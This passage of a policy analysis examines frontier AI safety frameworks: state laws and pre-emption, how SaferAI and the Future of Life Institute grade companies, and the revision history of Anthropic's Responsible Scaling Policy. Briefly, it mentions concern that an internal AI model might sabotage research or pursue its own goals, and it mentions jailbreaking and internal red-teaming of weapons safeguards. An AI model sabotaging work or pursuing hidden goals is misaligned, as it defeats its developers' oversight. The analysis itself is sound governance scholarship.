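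These laws can still help a critic. Before SB 53, a company could replace its framework without explaining why. Now a critic can compare the company's stated reason for a change with the old text and with what the company does next. If a company says it dropped a test because a better one exists, other researchers can ask to see the better test.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. When Khan wrote in June 2026, SB 53 was in force and pre-emption was still a proposal.

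OpenAI's version of that proposal, also from June, would copy the main requirements of the state laws into a federal law and block the states from regulating the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't stop their release.

Khan worries mainly that Congress could end the state requirements in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests and definitions that the federal system depends on. In between, companies might have fewer binding duties than they do now. If the federal law pre-empted the state rules without keeping the duty to publish reasons for changes to safety frameworks, critics would lose one of the public's few legal rights to an explanation.

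A federal law could also give critics a right to a response, which they lack now. Khan notes that a federal body would normally need notice-and-comment to revise binding requirements, and that OpenAI's proposal leaves this process out. If CAISI or another agency set binding thresholds through ordinary rulemaking, it would have to answer significant objections to them. Companies could comment too, with the advantages that industry has in other rulemakings. The duty to respond would fall on the agency, so a company could still ignore criticism of whatever it wrote for itself.

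### Voluntary frameworks and compliance documents

Some companies have responded to these laws by writing a compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law or differ from it.

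OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, archived by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI says the framework explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is the voluntary counterpart.

A company has good reason to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, because it can then be cautious with regulators without limiting an ambitious policy to what its lawyers will accept.

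The drawback is that the stronger promise may have no legal force. Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, but commits in its compliance document only to have senior staff review the test results. The model reaches the threshold, the staff review the results, and work continues. The company has broken its voluntary promise but followed the document it wrote for the law. California might argue that the voluntary policy is also part of the company's legal framework, or that the company misled its customers, but either argument would be harder to win.

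SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to the framework it publishes under the law. If only the compliance document counts as that framework, the company could rewrite its voluntary policy without giving a reason, as it could before 2026.

Critics therefore need to know which document they are trying to change. Most of the well-known criticism concerns the voluntary policies, which are older and contain the pledges people argue about, such as when to pause. If a critic gets a stricter threshold into a voluntary policy, the company can later drop it with little legal risk. Getting an existing promise copied into the compliance document might achieve more, because breaking it could then lead to a fine.

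Having two documents also gives outsiders more to watch. Software can help, but it sometimes flags changes that don't matter. In July 2026 ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, but the changes it had found were on the web page announcing the framework, where a title line had disappeared and the word "Loading" had been added.

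## Outside scores of safety frameworks, and whether they rise

Two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have scored AI companies' safety frameworks more than once. The scores are low, though the institute's framework grades rose for five of the seven companies it graded in both mid-2025 and mid-2026. Some of that rise probably came from changes in how the institute graded. Companies also made few of the framework changes it had asked for.

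### How SaferAI turns a framework into a score

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries like aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under SaferAI's four headings, from identifying risks to governance, and each heading counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers it fairly well but leaves important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

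One criterion is whether the company has stated how much risk it will accept. To get full marks, it must set a clear limit for every kind of risk in its framework, either as a number or as a description of an outcome.

Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies. For each kind of risk, it lists catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gives numbers for misuse of its models (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no limit for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining severe harm, and it declines to set a limit for models that might work against their developers.

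Another grader could reasonably rank xAI above Meta, because people can count deaths but could argue for a long time about whether economic damage is "widespread".

SaferAI combines Meta's 75% with much lower scores on other criteria. Meta scored 10% on expressing its limit as a probability multiplied by a severity, and almost every company scored 0% on explaining how it chose its limit. Meta's combined score for setting a limit is therefore 22%. Its score for analysing risks is 27%, and its overall score is 21%.

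In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would still get only 51%.

Small gaps between companies don't mean much. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such judgments could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The paper also contains two different figures for G42's governance, 38% and 42%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own work when it ranked G42 third.

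### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Its six subjects include the tests companies run, the harm their current products do, and their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff gather public evidence and send each company a survey of about 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

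A panel of six to eight academics and policy experts then gives each company a letter grade in each subject. Each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence, and not all of them grade every subject. The institute averages their grades, with an A+ worth 4.3 and an F worth 0, and keeps the individual grades confidential. A company can look up which sentence lost it points with SaferAI, but not with the Index.

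Three of seven companies answered the survey for the July 2025 edition, and five of nine did for July 2026. Companies earn credit under information sharing for answering it and, since December 2025, for endorsing the institute's own statement against developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. A company can therefore raise its overall score slightly by cooperating or agreeing with its graders, but neither affects its framework grade.

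### What happened to the grades

The table combines results from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions. It leaves out Mistral, which the institute has graded only once.

| Company | Framework grade, July 2025 | Framework grade, Dec. 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, Dec. 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
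| Anthropic | C | C+ | B− | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D− | D− | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | F | D− | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |

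Some framework grades rose without any improvement in a framework. Z.ai's grade went from an F to a D−, though it still hasn't published a framework. The reviewers gave it a little credit for having a safety team and signing broader commitments.

Anthropic's grade rose from a C to a C+ during 2025, apparently without a change to the text of its safety policy. SaferAI lists version 2.2 of the policy as current from May 2025 until version 3 came out in February 2026. The institute collected evidence until late June for its July edition and until early November for its December edition, so both panels probably read version 2.2.

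The institute changed its method between July and December. In July it used SaferAI's analysis of the frameworks, and the panel decided how to weight the parts. In December it kept SaferAI's list of subjects but left all the scoring to the panel, which had gained two members. Such changes can easily move a grade. If one of four reviewers would give a C and is replaced by someone who would give a B, the average rises by 0.25, nearly a full step on the grading scale.

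Google DeepMind's grade rose more, from a D+ to a C+, and the company published a new version of its framework in September 2025. But Stelling and colleagues scored that version and found five ways it had become weaker. For example, some definitions of dangerous abilities had become vaguer, and the company could now take competitors' risks into account when deciding whether to release a model. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% overall in July 2025 and gave the new version 20% too. The new version also covered more kinds of risk, which may have made up for the losses. Still, much of the rise in the Index grade probably came from the change in method.

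Anthropic's next rise, to a B−, followed a real revision. Version 3 dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted that change reversed, but they also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it for bringing in outside reviewers. A critic who cares mainly about the pause would say Anthropic got a higher grade for a worse framework.

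Meta is the best candidate for a real improvement. Its grade rose from a D+ to a C− in 2026, and the reviewers praised its framework for giving more detail on risks and how they could lead to harm. But the institute also says Meta had weakened its own commitment to pause. It notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, so Meta may have been responding to the law rather than to its grades.

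xAI's ratings fell. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but in the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers some information. SaferAI therefore lowered several of xAI's scores, and xAI's overall score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16%. The Index kept the framework at a D+ in December and listed its publication as progress, then lowered the grade to a D in 2026.

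The overall scores barely show a trend. For the seven companies in all three editions, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.64 in December 2025, then fell to 1.47. Z.ai and DeepSeek, neither of which has a framework, account for about two-thirds of the rise. In the December edition, the institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, to help them judge Chinese companies more fairly, and added a Chinese professor to the panel.

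Letter grades can make tiny changes look important. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 points between the last two editions of the Index, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C, apparently because the institute rounds down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, while one passage in the Index still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+.

SaferAI's earlier ratings are even harder to compare with its current ones. Its first round, in October 2024, scored companies out of 5 using a system described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI then looked at everything a company had published, including research papers, whereas it now looks only at frameworks. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports that Meta's score rose from 14% to 22% between the first round and July 2025.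 Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the first round.

The new method could explain both changes. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which the new method no longer counts. But Meta had also published its first framework in February 2025, which gave SaferAI more to score. Meta had promised that framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings, so the ratings probably didn't prompt it.

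### Which recommendations companies took up

Each edition of the Index includes recommendations for each company. If the grades influence companies, their later documents or conduct should reflect some of these recommendations. The table covers the main ones about frameworks and some about other topics.

| Company | Request | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Promised by December 2025 and published by July 2026 |
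| Anthropic | Replace vague thresholds with numbers tied to risks | December 2025 | Institute repeated the request |
| OpenAI | Rebuild its safety team | July 2025 | No progress reported |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | December 2025 | Institute repeated the request |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Shared details but had not published it by July 2026 |
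| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable and clarify who acts on them | December 2025 | Institute repeated the request |
| Meta | Test for more risks and publish the results | July 2025 | Institute repeated the request; more testing by July 2026 |
| Meta | Answer the survey | December 2025 | Answered it in 2026 |
| Meta | Clarify who decides about safeguards | December 2025 | Reviewers still found no board power over releases |
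| xAI | Bring its draft framework up to Anthropic's and OpenAI's level | July 2025 | Published a final version, with a lower grade than theirs |
| xAI | Set measurable thresholds and assign responsibilities | December 2025 | Reviewers still found nobody clearly in charge |
| Z.ai | Publish the framework it promised in Seoul | July 2025 | Not published by July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Publish a framework | July 2025 | Not published by July 2026 |
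| Alibaba Cloud | Publish a framework | December 2025 | Not published by July 2026 |

The clearest successes were Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and Meta's survey answers, but neither is part of a safety framework, and both required fairly little of the companies. In 2026 the institute was still asking for numerical thresholds, which could force a company to delay a profitable model.

Anthropic partly met one of the institute's requests about frameworks. In December 2025 the institute asked it to involve credibly independent outside evaluators. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic credit for committing to outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which it publishes regularly to assess the dangers its models pose. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit". The institute doesn't show that its request led to the commitment.

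Even Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may have had another cause. Within months of the request, Anthropic shared details of the policy and promised to publish it, which suggests that the Index helped. But SB 53's requirement for anonymous reporting channels was also about to take effect. OpenAI had already published its policy by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed that it had restricted what former employees could say about the company, so news coverage seems to have had more effect there than a grade could have.

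No company appears to have said publicly that it changed its framework because of a score from SaferAI or the Index. Companies have little reason to admit it, so their silence is only weak evidence that the scores had no effect. But the many repeated requests also suggest that the scores haven't had much effect on what companies write.

The institute's own lists of progress don't always help trace changes. In December 2025 it praised Meta for publishing a framework, although it had already graded Meta's framework in July.

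### How far the graders agree

Both SaferAI and the Index put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagree about Meta, which SaferAI put just ahead of Google DeepMind. The December 2025 Index put Meta well behind Google DeepMind and slightly behind xAI. SaferAI and that Index rank eight of the ten possible pairs of these five companies in the same order. With the July 2026 Index, they agree on nine.

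The Future of Life Institute described SaferAI's 2025 results as similar to its own, but the two assessments aren't independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The institute used SaferAI's analysis of frameworks in July 2025 and SaferAI's list of subjects after that. For the 2026 edition, SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its own assessment with the institute. If SaferAI misread a framework, the institute's panel could repeat the mistake.

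Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Meta to what each project measures. Meta commits more explicitly than Google DeepMind to working out how a risk could lead to harm and to monitoring models after release. The Index also counts research and testing, where Google DeepMind does better. AI Lab Watch, a rating project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also looks beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

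Google DeepMind made a similar point when it objected that SaferAI's 2025 rating didn't take into account all of its safety efforts, Semafor reported. SaferAI deliberately left some of them out. A research paper shows what a company did once, while a framework is supposed to commit the company to doing it again. Readers who want to know how safe Google DeepMind's models are should care about both, but the objection doesn't explain why the company wouldn't write more of its good practices into the framework.

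SaferAI's team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. That probably made the scores more consistent, but it hides how often the researchers disagreed at first. They could have reported how often they agreed before discussing the scores, as Fan and Yao did when they checked changes to EPA rules by hand. The Index's reviewers could show their disagreements more easily by publishing their individual grades without names.

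### What the scores leave out

A different standard can produce a very different score. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices the UK government listed in 2023, and the best company met 82% of them. The highest score SaferAI gave was 34%. The two groups assessed different documents at different times, so the gap doesn't mean that companies got worse. The UK list drew on what AI companies could plausibly do at the time, while SaferAI measures how close they are to industries with decades of experience.

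Those industries may not be the right model. A nuclear plant operator can use long records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail. An AI company has no such record of models helping people build biological weapons, so any probability it states to satisfy SaferAI may be close to a guess. A stated limit still gives outsiders something to hold the company to, as SaferAI argues.

The case for borrowing is stronger for governance. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without new science. A framework that combined the best governance practices from all twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance, but the median company scored 20%. On risk analysis, combining the best practices would give a score of only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may not be adopting known governance methods, while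 good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

A company can also raise its score by changing only what its framework says. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, but it can't tell whether the commitment is any good. If Google DeepMind added a sentence saying that it won't accept a model that could cause more than 1,000 deaths, its score on the acceptable-risk criterion would rise from 10%, perhaps to 50%, even if it ran the same tests and released the same models. The Future of Life Institute encouraged something like this in July 2025, when it listed ways for companies to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort".

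On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. These smaller or less advanced developers may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. They may also find it easier to make strong promises, because they don't expect to build a model dangerous enough that they would have to keep them.

A high score also doesn't show that a company follows its framework. SaferAI notes that xAI released a model without the test results it had committed to share. The Index partly captures this because it grades companies' testing separately. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B−, while its grade for assessing risks fell from a B to a C+. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that no company had run trials with human participants to measure how much its flagship model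 could help someone cause harm. They also found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests, so even the grades for conduct depend heavily on companies' own reports.

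## Criticism and revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, the longest revision record of any safety framework. It has credited readers with prompting only two changes, both small clarifications in April 2026. Criticism may have influenced a few others, including a new power to order outside reviews. The largest changes, such as dropping the pledge to pause development, went against what critics wanted. Anthropic explained them by citing its own experience and its competitors.

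### What the changelog records

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in early November. It ends with a changelog of each version's changes, often with reasons.

The public has no formal role in revising the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and is separate from Anthropic's investors. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders usually have no draft to comment on.

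The changelog is least helpful for the biggest revision, version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Its entry for that version is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere, while the entry for version 2.0 explains eleven changes. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) provides marked-up copies showing every edit for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but critics had to work out for themselves which promises Anthropic had removed.

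The table compares each revision with what outsiders had asked for. GovAI, which appears in it, is an AI policy research organization.

| Version | Outside requests before it | Main changes | Anthropic's reason | Match with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct. 2024 | More exact limits on risk | Fewer tests fixed in advance, longer gaps between tests, new reports on models and safeguards | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent deadlines led to rushed work | Mostly runs against them |
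| 2.1, March 2025 | Clearer thresholds | More detailed thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests early | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Partly matches |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None known for this change | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Runs against later criticism |
| 3.0, Feb. 2026 | Numerical thresholds, independent evaluators | Pause pledge dropped, Risk Reports and safety goals added, some outside review | One company can't keep risk low alone | Runs against them on pausing, partly matches on review |
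| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer wording in two places | Both passages clarified | Readers had pointed them out | Matches |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Outside review in more cases | Trust can request reviews and must approve reviewers | None given | Partly matches |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None known for this change | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | A better fit with the danger | Unrelated |
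| 3.4, July 2026 | More attention to AI speeding up research | Narrower AI research threshold, redactions disclosed, full reports to fewer staff | Problems raised in "discussion", and the company's growth | Mixed |

A match in the table doesn't mean that a critic caused the change. The two clarifications in version 3.1 are the only changes with both a known request and a public statement from Anthropic connecting the request to the new text.

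### Looser tests in version 2.0

Version 1.0 sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company was supposed to pause.

Version 2.0 kept that promise but left Anthropic more room to decide when it applied. The company would now make a case that a model was still far enough from being dangerous, rather than run tests it had named in advance. It would test a model comprehensively after six months of improvements rather than three. A model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own would now lead to further tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

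SaferAI called the update a step backwards, because general descriptions had replaced some of the more exact thresholds and safeguards. Writers on AI safety forums made similar complaints. Outsiders can see whether a model passed if the company named the test and passing score in advance, but a company that makes a general case for safety afterwards can choose the tests that support it.

Anthropic answered that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or trigger expensive safeguards when the danger is still far away. This is a reasonable point about a young science, since a 2023 test of biological knowledge might be of little use in assessing a model that can plan and run experiments. But Anthropic could have kept a few fixed tests as a minimum and added better ones as it developed them.

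When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also admitted that it had broken some of its own rules. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The old policy required a safety margin for further growth in a model's training, but the tests in one subject weren't designed to show that the margin existed. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company also replaced the tasks it used to test autonomy without updating the policy, though one reading of the policy required an update. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

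In two of these cases, Anthropic relaxed the rule it had missed. It doubled the testing interval and removed the specific safety margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict model abilities that precisely. Missing a deadline by three days is a weak reason to double the interval, though Anthropic also said the extra days had produced better tests. The revised rules were easier to keep, an improvement by one measure, but they gave outsiders less frequent checks. Anthropic's own experience explains these changes much better than anything critics said.

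Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more room to loosen its restrictions, a change that attracted less attention but mattered more later. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This broader exception was in a footnote, and it isn't among the eleven changes listed in the changelog.

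### A narrower security standard in version 2.2

ASL-3, the third safety level, includes a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the standard's scope were highly sophisticated employees working under the control of a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

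Anthropic called this change a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, criticised the late change. Relaxing the requirement so close to the release makes it look as though Anthropic was not going to meet it.

Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 was mostly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thought they were more likely to get that help by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) than through stolen weights. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 concerned AI research, and there Anthropic's main worry was that a model inside the company might sabotage its work.

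The argument about jailbreaks is sound but incomplete. The number of capable employees isn't a good measure of the risk, because one successful theft could put a model without safeguards in the hands of anyone the thief chose to give it to. The reasoning also doesn't explain why Anthropic narrowed the standard when it did, since it knew about jailbreaks when it wrote the earlier version and could have narrowed it then.

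None of this proves that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The company may have read its own requirements more closely as the release approached, when the exact wording began to matter. Either way, the release schedule probably explains the change better than outside pressure does, because critics complained only after they had seen the change.

The issue of insider threats came up again in 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy recommends that developers of AI that can automate research be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed that recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his review of the February rewrite. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own.

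### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026. It divided the old promises into a short list of things Anthropic would do regardless of what its competitors did and a longer list of recommendations for the industry.

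Anthropic gave two main reasons for revising the policy. The first is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the best models. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to find that no model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that one had would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

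Anthropic's records illustrate the second reason. One of the thresholds in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

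To its credit, Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It released the report on Opus 4.6 the same day. So it did some of the work the old rule called for while avoiding the finding that would have made that work compulsory.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the development of version 3.0 and published a long personal defense of it. Williams and Freund quote him calling the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change" in the new version. He stressed how much effort the existing ASL-3 protections had taken, and said that the highest security level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND isn't currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. He saw the rewrite mainly as a way to fix design flaws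 in a policy he had always considered a first attempt.

Critics on the forums replied that the details of a first attempt can change without giving up its main idea, in this case that the company would stop if a model became too dangerous. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the pledge. A third complained of a financial conflict of interest because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when the company went public.

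Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have read the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans based on such a promise. He pointed out that the policy had always let Anthropic revise it, and that his own earlier writing on such commitments had discussed exceptions for when competitors were reckless. An Anthropic colleague added that these policies were supposed to lead to regulation, and that regulation was now extremely unlikely.

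The disagreement is partly about what counts as a commitment. The critics argue that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite its promise whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. That standard would rule out nearly every voluntary policy, since a company can always change its own documents. But Anthropic could have made the old promise harder to change, for example by requiring several months' notice before weakening it.

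Williams and Freund are less troubled than many critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the exception made the old pledge conditional. They still think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. The 2024 changelog supports them, because it didn't mention that the exception had expanded from covering a global emergency to covering a careless competitor.

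Even with the exception, the two versions also differ when Anthropic can't tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. Under the old policy, it had to keep to its own strict standard unless it could show that the exception applied. Under the new one, it can go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are being careful.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match them. Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless. Critics worry mostly about that situation,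 which Anthropic also describes when it explains why it dropped the pledge.

None of the four revisions that followed restored the pledge, as critics had wanted. In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to readers who had found the text unclear by adding that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, though this had always been true. The current text says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which doesn't oblige it to pause.

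### Why GovAI became more positive

Williams and Freund say their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention.

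They became more positive after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honored it, and by its own account fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it wasn't going to pause alone, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option.

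Anthropic mostly offered information. Its new Risk Reports come out every three to six months and explain why the company went ahead despite the risks. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it says aren't hard commitments. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost was similar.

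Mowshowitz changed his mind too, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was skeptical of the reports at first and "was wrong", because the August edition contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. All three critics came to value the replacement, though none decided that the old pledge had been worthless.

Williams and Freund also said their verdict would depend on what Anthropic did next, and there is some early evidence. By April 2026 the company had met two Roadmap goals: launching ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Those were fairly easy, since a company can launch a project without finishing it. A harder goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find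 such workarounds. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Williams and Freund had complained about this kind of self-reporting.

They also worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. Many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could copy a weaker promise too.

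### Rewording the AI research threshold

Critics may have had the most effect on a technical definition. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangerous abilities appear before anyone is ready. Its policy has included a threshold for this speedup since version 2.0, and Anthropic has reworded the threshold's definition several times.

Version 2.1 split the threshold into a lower one, the entry-level researcher test, and an upper one, a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of model abilities. Version 3.0 kept only the upper threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

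Anthropic said in April that readers had noticed this could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company meant the first.

The choice makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and better algorithms triple what developers can do with it, so progress is ninefold. Two such years make it 81-fold. Reaching 81-fold progress in one year while computing power still only triples would require algorithms to improve 27-fold, as much as they do in three normal years.

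Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR assumes that labor and experiments matter equally. If the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, improving algorithms three times as fast then takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for the labor needed is roughly four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, since new ideas get harder to find. Under the other reading, doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough.

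The new definition was clearer to readers and harder for a model to meet. Anthropic probably intended this meaning all along, because version 2.1 already described the upper threshold in terms of the overall growth of abilities. Anthropic said on its updates page that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it said that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent better.

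One of those changes was to the standard for comparison. Version 3.0 used the actual pace from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 used the pace Anthropic would expect today if AI weren't contributing much to the research. Version 3.1 also made clear that a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Version 3.4 added another comparison in July. Progress now has to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic counts a pace as sustained if it lasts at least three generations of models.

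Suppose abilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 6 points without AI's help, but with that help it is 13. That is more than twice 6, so it would meet the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the pace would have to reach 20, twice the earlier maximum.

Anthropic said that the question had "come up in discussion". The threshold is meant to identify when AI progress starts to accelerate itself, and if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the old pace rather than speed up, which is a coherent reason for the change. The change also makes the threshold harder to cross in another way, because continuing the trend must now seem likely to cause still more acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it could.

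Anthropic doesn't say who took part in that discussion, but METR may have. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, objecting that the report's argument didn't account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. But METR was criticising the report rather than the policy, and its objection was a reason to pay attention to acceleration earlier. The July wording requires more acceleration than before, so if METR's review started the discussion, the result wasn't what one would expect from the review.

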